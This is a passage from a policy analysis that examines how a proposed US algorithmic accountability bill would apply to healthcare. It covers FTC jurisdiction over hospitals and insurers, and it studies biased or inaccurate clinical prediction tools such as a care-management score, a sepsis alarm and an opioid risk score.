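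The bill's text supports only part of this account. The FTC would standardise the reports and publish templates, as Choudhury and Chaudhry suggest, but it would do so for all fields alike. The bill would not require the transparent model they describe. Section 4(a)(8)(B) would require a company to assess what information patients and their representatives can get about a system, but it does not mention clinicians. If a vendor's software gave doctors no sources, the vendor could record that fact and leave the software unchanged. The bill also would not settle who pays when a doctor follows a wrong suggestion, which the paper discusses at length.

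Papers on the 2019 version made more limited claims. *Predictably unequal* described the bill as a proposal for the FTC to require fairness assessments from organisations that use personal information in algorithmic decisions. *Structural racism in precision medicine* reported criticisms that the bill relied on the FTC, gave affected communities no way to take part, and did not make assessments public. The 2023 text partly addresses the last two. Relying on the FTC is a larger problem in healthcare than the first criticism implied, because most American hospitals are probably outside the agency's jurisdiction.

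### Access to care and the care itself

A decision about healthcare would be critical only if its effect on someone's life related to "access to or the cost, terms, or availability of" that care. Under Section 3(b)(1)(I)(i), the FTC would define this phrase, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of the bill's current text.

| Tool | What it does | Would the phrase cover it? |
|---|---|---|
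| Prior-authorisation system | Helps an insurer decide whether to approve a treatment in advance | Yes |
| Selection for extra care | Chooses which patients get a nurse's regular calls and earlier appointments | Yes |
| Imaging queue | Moves urgent-looking scans up a radiologist's list | Probably |
| Sepsis alert | Warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection | Depends on the FTC |
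| Note-taking assistant | Drafts the record of a consultation | Usually not |
| Consumer health chatbot | Tells a user whether a symptom needs a doctor | Depends on who offers it, and on the FTC |

Prior authorisation affects both access to care and its cost. Suppose an insurer's software approves 80 of every 100 requests at once and sends the other 20 to staff, who refuse 8. The software determines which patients wait and risk a refusal, even though it never refuses anyone itself, and the bill covers the whole process, including the staff's part. Hospital software that chooses which patients get discounts would be an equally clear case, because it affects the cost of care.

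Selecting patients for a programme of extra care clearly counts as a decision about access to healthcare, because the programme is itself healthcare and patients the software does not select do not get it. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* describes one such tool, which identifies patients likely to need complex care. This appears to be the software Senator Booker cited when he introduced the bill.

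An imaging tool that reorders a queue can delay some scans, even though the radiologist eventually reads them all. If she reads ten an hour, a scan that drops from fifth place to forty-fifth waits four hours longer. The bill's term "availability" seems broad enough to include when a service is available. The delay would be material for a patient with a stroke, though trivial for one with a sore knee. A hospital could not assess the tool for stroke patients alone, because it doesn't know who they are until someone reads the scans.

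A hospital could argue that a sepsis alert does not affect a patient's access to healthcare, because she already has a bed, nurses and a doctor, and the alert affects only how well they treat her. Her lawyer could reply that if the software misses her sepsis and she gets antibiotics six hours late, the treatment was not available when she needed it. Both arguments fit the bill's wording, so the answer would depend largely on the FTC's definition.

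The bill would usually not cover note-taking software, but the notes it produces can be used in a critical decision. If a draft note leaves out that a patient has already tried a cheaper drug, her insurer may refuse to pay for the more expensive one. Choudhury and Chaudhry think that software which recommends diagnoses or treatments needs more trust than software which summarises notes, because more is at stake. The FTC could make a similar distinction, provided it treated note-taking software that also suggests diagnoses as diagnostic software.

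A clinic that used a chatbot to decide who may book an appointment would be controlling access to care. The bill is less clear about an independent chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to rest at home, because he decides for himself whether to go to hospital. The definition of a critical decision does not specify who must make it, so a literal reading could include the man's own decision. But section 4(a)(8) refers to people contesting, correcting and appealing decisions, which suggests the drafters had in mind decisions a company makes about someone else.

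### Why diagnosis is the hardest case

According to *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities*, medicine mainly uses automated decision systems to diagnose patients, choose therapies and allocate resources. Resource allocation fits the bill's wording more easily than diagnosis does, although a wrong diagnosis can do as much harm as a refusal to pay for care.

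Suppose software tells a dermatologist that a mole is harmless and she agrees, but it is a melanoma. On a narrow reading, the patient still had access to the healthcare he came for, which was a diagnosis, even though it was wrong. On a broad reading, the mistake denied him access to the surgery he needed, because a diagnosis determines which treatments a patient can get. The dermatologist's agreement would make no difference on either reading, because the software's result need only be "a basis" for the decision.

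The text gives some support to both the broad and the narrow reading. A critical decision can be a "decision or judgment", and a diagnosis is a judgment, which supports the broad reading. The education field expressly includes "assessment", whereas the healthcare field names only branches of care. A supporter of the narrow reading could argue that the drafters deliberately left the evaluation of a person out of the healthcare field. A supporter of the broad reading could answer that including "assessment" under education shows that evaluating a person can relate to access. The provisions on appeals fit a refused claim better than a misread scan, which slightly favours the narrow reading.

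The narrow reading would leave out much of the software that doctors worry about, while the broad one could include a digital thermometer, because it uses computation and gives a parent a basis for deciding whether a child needs a doctor. The FTC could avoid both problems by covering software that helps determine whether a patient gets a treatment and excluding devices that only report a measurement. A court would probably accept a reasonable line of this kind, since the bill expressly gives the agency the task of drawing it.

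Section 3(b)(2)(B) would also let the FTC create subcategories with their own requirements. For example, the FTC could ask insurers to count refusals and successful appeals, and makers of diagnostic software to count missed cases and false alarms.

### For-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals

The bill would place no duties on an organisation outside the FTC's jurisdiction, even for decisions that are clearly critical. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives the agency power over "persons, partnerships, or corporations". It defines a corporation as one that carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members", which excludes a genuine charity.

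The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counts 6,100 hospitals. Of these, 5,121 are community hospitals, which are nonfederal, short-stay general and specialist hospitals open to the public. The rest include 656 psychiatric hospitals and 210 federal ones.

| Owner | Community hospitals | Share | Would the hospital have duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit organisation | 2,984 | 58% | Probably not |
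| For-profit investors | 1,224 | 24% | Yes, above the bill's thresholds |
| State or local government | 913 | 18% | Probably not |

The bill would leave out roughly three-quarters of community hospitals. A for-profit chain would have to assess its prior discounts, extra-care programmes and other critical decisions, as well as its software for hiring nurses and planning their shifts, which falls under employment. Being small would not exempt a hospital in the chain, because the receipts test combines the receipts of companies under common control.

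Tax exemption alone does not determine whether the FTC has jurisdiction over a nonprofit hospital. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC Chairman Ferguson says the agency examines the organisation's main purpose, the benefits it gives to related companies or individuals, and whether those companies or individuals use it to make money. The FTC can only decide this case by case, according to KFF's *What the FTC's New Protections From Non-Compete Agreements Mean*.

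When the FTC banned most clauses that stop workers from joining a competitor in 2024, it said its jurisdiction probably extended to "some portion" of tax-exempt hospitals and of state and local hospitals, the American Hospital Association (2024) reported. An analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare thought the FTC could succeed only against a hospital whose conduct, such as enriching insiders, would endanger its nonprofit status. A court blocked the rule on the separate ground that the FTC lacked authority to issue it, and the FTC later dropped its appeals.

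Court decisions mostly favour nonprofits. In *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1969), a federal appeals court held that the agency had no jurisdiction over genuinely charitable corporations. In a more recent case, described in *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits, even sham ones, court rules* (2024), the FTC alleged that a publicly traded company had set up Grand Canyon University in Arizona as a nonprofit to advance its own business, and that one man ran the university while receiving pay linked to the company's results. The court still dismissed the claims against the university. GALA's *FTC Forges Ahead in Court Battle on FTC Act's Scope* reports that the agency kept litigating and lost. If the court was right, even a nonprofit hospital that served mainly to enrich a management company could be exempt.

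The FTC is now trying a different argument against medical associations. In June 2026 it and four states sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, ABC News' *Federal Trade Commission sues leading transgender health group* (2026) reported. The FTC's *Brief in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the association, though a nonprofit, makes misleading claims about treatments for minors to benefit its members financially. According to the law firm McDermott, the association replies that it publishes professional guidance, not advertising. The court told it to answer an amended complaint by 8 September. A victory for the FTC could extend the bill to groups such as a heart specialists' society that licenses a risk calculator. It would matter less for charitable hospitals, which usually have no members who could profit.

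Ferguson points out that the FTC can send investigative demands to any "legal entity", even one it could not take enforcement action against. On that view, the FTC could ask a nonprofit hospital for records of how a vendor's software performed, even if the hospital had no duty to assess the software. The power has practical limits. The Endocrine Society, a nonprofit for hormone specialists, took the agency to court over the demand at issue in Ferguson's order. On 22 June 2026, the FTC told the court that it had formally withdrawn the demand (Gibson and Hefter, 2026, *Endocrine Society v. Federal Trade Commission*).

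Public hospitals have a separate defence. Mondaq describes state and local hospitals as generally outside the FTC's jurisdiction under the state action doctrine, which shields states' own conduct from federal competition law. The National Law Review calls the status of university hospitals and similar bodies unsettled. Because the doctrine concerns competition law, it may not determine who must write an impact assessment, but courts would also hesitate to treat a state as a "person" under the bill. Federal hospitals, such as those for veterans, are also government bodies.

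Some companies working inside exempt hospitals would have duties of their own. The National Law Review notes that nonprofit hospitals sometimes hire for-profit staffing companies. If a radiology company with $90 million in receipts read a charity hospital's scans and used software to set the order in which it read them, the company would have to assess that process but the hospital would not, assuming the FTC's definition covered this kind of ordering.

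### Insurers, Medicare and Medicaid

Insurers are not on the U.S. Code's list of exempt businesses, which includes banks and airlines, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves the "business of insurance" largely to the states. Under that act, the FTC's statute applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. In 1958, in *FTC v. National Casualty*, the Supreme Court relied on this rule to stop the agency from acting against health insurers' advertisements in states with their own laws on the subject. Congress removed most of health insurers' protection from federal competition law in January 2021, but the limit still applies to consumer protection law, through which the bill would operate.

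An insurer could therefore argue that the bill does not cover its prior-authorisation system in states that regulate such systems. Section 9(a)(2)(A) would support this argument, because it requires the FTC to enforce the bill "with the same jurisdiction" as it has under its own statute.

The FTC would have two replies. First, Section 2(7)(A) depends on whether the agency has jurisdiction over the company, and a for-profit insurer is not on the list of exempt businesses. Second, insurers do many things that are not the business of insurance. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an insurer was not engaged in that business when it asked an outside committee of chiropractors whether treatments were necessary and charges reasonable. Buying a vendor's automated opinion on whether a scan is necessary looks similar, but refusing to pay for the scan looks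 more like insurance, because it decides what the policy covers.

The insurer probably has the better argument where a state closely regulates prior authorisation. Exempting insurers there would be odd, since prior authorisation is the clearest critical decision in the table of health tools. Congress could prevent this by stating in the bill that it applies to insurers, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act makes an exception for federal laws that specifically relate to insurance. A nonprofit insurer would still have the same defence as a nonprofit hospital.

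Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. States generally cannot regulate these plans as insurance, so the insurer's argument would be weaker. The employer might also have duties under the bill, because it would be using the insurer's process to decide what its plan pays for.

The bill would place no duties on the government agencies that run Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes. But private insurers cover many of the people in each programme. Federal law displaces most state regulation of private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, so those insurers would have less state law to rely on. This is an inference from how the statutes fit together, and a court might instead hold that Congress meant only the health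 department to supervise such plans. A for-profit contractor that ran automated approvals for a state's Medicaid programme could also have duties if it met the thresholds.

### Software sold to an exempt hospital

Suppose a for-profit vendor with $30 million in receipts sells software that selects patients for extra care. Its only customer is a nonprofit hospital with $900 million in receipts. The bill might impose duties on the vendor, but it would impose none on the hospital.

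As with a vendor that sells credit scores to an exempt bank, the customer need only meet clause (i) of section 2(7)(A), which does not include the jurisdiction test. The hospital uses the software for critical decisions and is far above the $50 million threshold, so on a literal reading it meets clause (i) and the vendor is a covered entity. Section 3(b)(1)(F) supports this reading. It expressly limits voluntary reports to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, which suggests the drafters would have put the same limit in clause (i) if they had intended it.

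The contrary reading, that only customers under the FTC's jurisdiction count, relies on section 3(b)(1)(C). That section would require every organisation that meets clause (i) to disclose its "status as a covered entity" to its suppliers, but the nonprofit hospital has no such status to disclose. The drafters therefore seem to have assumed that anyone who meets clause (i) is a covered entity.

A second argument for the contrary reading applies specifically to nonprofits. Clause (ii) refers to a customer that is a "person, partnership, or corporation", and section 9(a)(2)(A) would have the FTC enforce the bill as though the terms of the FTC Act were part of it. Under the FTC Act, a charity is not a "corporation", and GALA reports that the Grand Canyon court did not accept the university as a "person, partnership, or corporation" either. A bank is a corporation, although the FTC Act exempts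 banks by name. A vendor that sells only to nonprofit hospitals therefore has a better defence than one that sells only to banks.

The literal reading still seems slightly stronger, because section 9 is about enforcement and does not clearly change the definitions in section 2. The vendor is also an ordinary company under the FTC's jurisdiction, whoever its customers are. But a court could reasonably decide the other way, so Congress should settle the point in the text.

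The dispute matters mainly for vendors that sell only to nonprofit and public hospitals. A vendor that also sold the software to even one large for-profit chain, or reasonably expected such a chain to use it, would be covered on either reading. Most companies that sell to hospitals nationwide would probably meet that test.

Patients at the nonprofit hospital would benefit somewhat from the vendor's assessment, because the vendor would have to test whether its software underestimates some groups' needs, and a correction would reach every hospital that installed the new version. But nobody would have to assess the hospital's own part in the process, such as the score it requires for admission to the programme or the doctors' power to override it. A vendor could also argue that the duty to attempt a remedy falls only on whoever runs the decision process. If that is right, neither the vendor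 nor the hospital would have to attempt one.

If the hospital wrote the software itself, there would be no assessment, because there would be no vendor to carry it out. The hospital could not take part voluntarily either, because section 3(b)(1)(F) is open only to organisations under the FTC's jurisdiction.

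## The assessment applied to three health systems

Outsiders have found serious faults in three products that American hospitals and clinics use widely: a tool that selects patients for extra care, an alarm for sepsis, and a score for the risk of opioid misuse. Comparing each fault with section 4(a) of the Senate text shows which requirement would have called for the missing check, and whether the company had the data to carry it out. The comparison assumes that the bill would cover both the maker and the decision, which is least certain for the sepsis alarm.

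### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse, is expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest. They used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores for extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

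At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. That is true on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though all of them had insurance. Obermeyer and his co-authors suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the care Black patients receive.

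Suppose two women each have four chronic conditions. Care for one will cost $12,000 next year, and care for the other, who can't easily get time off for appointments, will cost $10,200. If the cut-off is $11,000, only the first woman gets a nurse, even if the software predicts both costs exactly.

A test of how well the software predicted cost would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Section 4(a)(4)(A) would let the company define successful performance as an accurate prediction of cost. It could then compare the races, as section 4(a)(4)(E) would require, and truthfully report very little difference. This definition would not have looked odd, because the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how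 well they predicted cost.

Section 4(a)(7)(B) would have offered a better chance of finding the fault, because it would require the company to explain why it used its data and what alternatives it explored. Obermeyer and colleagues explored some alternatives by training three new versions of the tool in the same way, again without using race, and changing only the outcome each version learned to predict. The table describes the patients each version placed in the top 3%.

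| Outcome predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients in the original tool's top group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but it does not predict what a corrected tool would do, because the swaps relied on illnesses that the hospital would know about only later and never brought in a sicker white patient. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what retraining could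 achieve.

After hearing from the researchers, the maker repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the outcome the algorithm predicted to a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The maker had the data to run this test years earlier, and the bill might have prompted it to do so. But a company that sincerely thought cost was a good stand-in for illness could also have answered section 4(a)(7)(B) in one sentence.

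The bill's requirements might also have helped other people notice the problem. The duty to consult could have brought in a nurse who knew which patients were missing appointments. The public repository would list the type of measure a company uses, so a researcher who read that a hospital used cost to judge how well it found sick patients might have asked why. Without these requirements, the public had little information. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the study named neither the tool nor its maker, and eight of the top health insurers declined to comment on the findings.

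The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. An assessment of the whole decision process, which the bill would require, could have shown the hospital that the doctors' review was a weak check on the scores.

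The maker and the researchers planned to build better measures of health into a later version. Because of the study, the training duty in section 4(a)(5) would now require any company building such a tool to teach its staff about this one. The bill would therefore be more useful against a repeat of the mistake than it would have been against the original.

### The sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells electronic record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used at the time of the Michigan study described below. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in deaths.

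Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The study set the alarm to go off at a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It caught only 183 cases that doctors had not already treated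 in time.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from hospital bills. He says it dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test partly by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not useful to patients.

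Section 4(a)(4)(D) would require the missing comparison between performance in tests and performance in use. However, if Epic had used its own definition of sepsis for both, the figures might have matched and the report would have shown no problem. The FTC could prevent this by telling makers of medical alarms to count only warnings that come before a clinician acts.

It is less clear that Epic would have had the data. Hospitals hold the records that show who developed sepsis, and section 4(a)(12)(B) would let a vendor report that it lacked information about how its customers use a system. Results from one or two hospitals would not have been enough. Outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict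 depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested the revised model for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing staff the scores.

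| Version | Tested by | Where | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | Epic's own tests | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| First | Wong and colleagues, 2021 | University of Michigan | 0.63 |
| First | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Revised | Epic | Three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Revised | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Revised | Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Mass General Brigham | 0.85 to 0.94 |

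This time the results supported Epic's figures, and the revised model performed better than the first one at every site. It still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues in 2026 set it to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

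The range in the last row of the table comes entirely from the definition of sepsis, because the model and the patients were the same. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public health monitoring. A vendor free to choose the definition could report the highest AUC. The share of alarms that were correct was highest under the research definition, so which definition makes the model look best depends on the figure the vendor reports.

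An AUC can also be calculated without some of the patients. Following Epic's advice, the 2026 study ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably ill when they arrived, so a prediction might not have helped them much. Still, a summary report that omitted them would make the alarm look more useful than it is.

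Even a careful comparison of tests with real use can be misleading for an alarm, because the alarm can affect the result. If an alert leads a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the usual research definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as correct. Wong and his co-authors thought this effect was small in their study, because sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use. Running a model silently first, as Mass General Brigham did, avoids the problem. The four health systems in the other study could not do this because they already depended on the alarm for patient care.

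By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Under the bill, Epic would have to report on both versions every year while it supplied them. If the FTC required AUCs based on the same definition, it could see that many hospitals were using the worse version. Epic's duty to attempt a remedy, if it applied to a vendor at all, might require no more than urging those customers to upgrade.

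### The opioid score and the pets

In their summary on the U.S. Senate website, the sponsors give the example of pets' prescriptions being counted as their owners'. The example comes from a 2021 Wired article, *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?*, about NarxCare, a product of Appriss Health, now called Bamboo Health.

Most US states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and certain other drugs. According to a product sheet from Appriss Health (2019), NarxCare draws on two years of these records. *Fighting Addiction or Denying Care?* explains that NarxCare considers the drugs and doses, the number of doctors and pharmacies involved, and whether any prescriptions overlap. NarxCare then produces scores for the risk that a patient will misuse drugs and a separate score, from 0 to 999, for the risk of an overdose.

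Suppose a woman takes an opioid for back pain and collects a sedative for her dog, and the pharmacy records both under her name. She would appear to have two prescribers and a dangerous combination of drugs.

Section 4(a)(7)(C)(ii) would require the company to document the quality of its data, how it evaluated that quality, and what it did to correct the data. Judging by how the score works, the company could probably have found this mistake by comparing prescribers with lists of licensed vets, since a system that counts a patient's prescribers must be able to tell them apart. It might still have missed some vets. It could have corrected only its own calculation, because the underlying records belong to the states, which the bill does not cover.

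The sponsors write that the system "denied pain medications to patients", which suggests that the software refused them. The maker told Wired that a score is not meant to determine anyone's treatment and that only a doctor can do that, but some clinicians seem to treat a score as decisive. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Elizabeth Amirault, who went to an Indiana hospital in severe pain in August 2022. Amirault, who had never heard of the score, recalled a nurse practitioner saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." Under the bill, it would be enough that the score was one basis for the decision, whatever the maker intended.

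The review of notice, explanation and appeal under section 4(a)(8) would have shown how little a patient like the woman with the dog could do about her score. A useful explanation would tell her that it would fall from 450 to 200 without the sedative. *About NarxCare*, Appriss Health's information sheet for patients, instead refers most questions to the patient's doctor, pharmacist or state database. But the doctor didn't calculate the score, the pharmacist may have recorded the prescription correctly, and the state doesn't control the formula.

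The company would not have to improve this arrangement, but a few dozen complaints from pet owners in its records would make it hard to deny that the harm was likely. Whoever ran the decision process would then have to attempt a remedy. The cheapest remedy would be to exclude vets' prescriptions for everyone, which would help patients more than an appeal that each of them had to find and win.

A more basic question is whether the score predicts overdoses well enough for doctors to rely on it. Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management* quotes a paper that lists NarxCare among products that entered clinical care "without rigorous external validation". Section 4(a)(4) would have called for a test, but the company may well have lacked the data, because a prescription database shows what patients collected and not what happened to them afterwards. The company would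 have needed hospital and death records from someone else.

The result would also depend on the measure. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* describes a study of a different product, Epic's opioid risk score. The tool had a 99.7% success rate in identifying low-risk patients, but it had flagged as high risk only 185, or about 8%, of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or received a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Both figures are possible because these outcomes are rare, so a tool that called almost everyone low risk would usually be right. The FTC would therefore also need to ask for the number of cases missed.

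### Small groups, untested repairs and missing information

Even a large and willing hospital system could not make some of the bill's comparisons between groups. Dutta and colleagues studied 198,494 hospital visits. Their category for people who were multiracial, Native American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander contained 2,268 visits and only 36 cases of sepsis under the research definition. The AUC for this group could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for all patients. Under the Medicare-based definition, the group had ten cases. A hospital with a tenth as many patients might have one, and could not estimate the AUC for Native American women over 65.

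Larger groups are easier to test. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found no sign that the revised sepsis model worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. Combining results from many hospitals would make smaller groups easier to test. The bill does not require companies to do this, but the FTC could add up the counts in their summary reports if every company used the same definition of sepsis.

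Finding a bias is useful only if someone can reduce it, and the evidence that existing methods do so is weaker than it looks. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Thirty reported that their method reduced bias. None tested the method in real clinical use or gathered patients' or doctors' views on how large a reduction would matter. The studies had no common standard of success, and failures may have gone unpublished. The review also lists the study of the care-management tool as showing no observable effect, although that study reported the 84% reduction described earlier.

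The review stops just before the spread of large language models, so its findings may not apply to newer systems. For older ones, it suggests that a company could try a remedy in good faith, see better results on its historical data and still not help patients. The bill would partly address this by requiring companies to keep testing after launch. If companies did this properly, the tests would supply the evidence from real use that all 35 studies lacked.

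Many hospitals would struggle to do their part of the assessment. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of AI in American hospitals, write that health systems commonly install predictive tools without first testing them on their own patients. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where ten healthcare organisations discussed how to tell whether a new AI product would worsen health inequalities. They had no standard procedure to follow. The organisers have since written one, but they warn that most healthcare organisations may lack the staff, skills and data it requires.

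Vendors could do more of the work, but the sepsis model's varying results show that a vendor's test can't replace a local one. Explaining a problem also takes more information than finding it. The Michigan researchers needed only scores and patient records to show that the first sepsis model worked badly. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain why the care-management tool was biased because they also knew what went into it and what it was built to predict, and they describe such access as rare. Without it, a hospital might discover that its Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores and still not know what to fix. The bill would not entitle the hospital to the vendor's information.

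## What health rules already require and what the bill would add

Since January 2025, a federal rule has given many hospitals some information from vendors that the bill would let vendors keep to themselves. That part of the rule ends on 28 December 2026. The rule is one of several health rules that overlap with the bill. The table lists the main ones as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Which tools | What it requires | Status |
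|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device law | Makers of software that counts as a device | Image analysis and some decision support | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually before sale | In force; guidance revised in January 2026 |
| Health-IT certification rule | Developers who seek certification | Predictive tools supplied with certified records software | Disclosure of 31 facts; risk management | Both duties end on 28 December 2026 |
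| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals, other providers and insurers that take federal health money | Tools that support clinical decisions, automated or not | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks of discrimination | In force |
| Medicare Advantage rules, 42 CFR 422.101 and 422.566 | Insurers that run private Medicare plans | Any method of deciding coverage | A decision on each patient's own circumstances; expert review before a refusal | In force |
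| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers that the state regulates | Software used to judge medical necessity | A licensed clinician for every refusal; periodic review of the tool | In force since January 2025 |

### What the Food and Drug Administration reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Before selling it, the maker usually has to show that it is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. The FDA can block the sale, a power the bill would not give the FTC. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, but most do not have to send the FDA yearly figures on how well the software works for different groups.

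Congress exempted some software from this system in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Decision-support software is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work from medical information, and it must advise a health professional, not a patient. Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for the advice, so that she does not rely primarily on the software, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

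A program that marks a possible stroke on a brain scan fails the first test and is a device. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the doctor the guideline and laboratory result behind the suggestion could pass all four tests. A sepsis score is harder to classify, because a doctor may see the score and some of the inputs but be unable to work out why the model combined them as it did.

The FDA changed how it interprets these tests on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the present chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions the statute does not contain. Cooley calls the changes incremental, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe them as "more than minor" and think it unusual that the agency did not ask for public comment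 first. Such guidance is not binding, so a later commissioner could change it just as quickly.

The same statute excludes administrative software, including tools that determine eligibility for health benefits or manage the health of a population. An insurer's prior-authorisation system is outside FDA review, and the tool that selected patients for extra care probably is too. The bill covers these health decisions most clearly. The FDA's powers are strongest over diagnostic software, where the bill's wording is least certain, so the bill would duplicate FDA regulation less than their shared subject matter suggests.

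### The disclosure rule that is about to end

The health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

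Under a rule that ONC issued in December 2023, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built it, who paid for it, what data it learned from, whom it was meant for and how well it performed. The rule's definition of a predictive tool, quoted in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), covers models that "derive relationships from training or example data", which excludes the kind of simple formula that the bill would include. The requirement also applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a separate product that a hospital bought from another supplier might not be covered.

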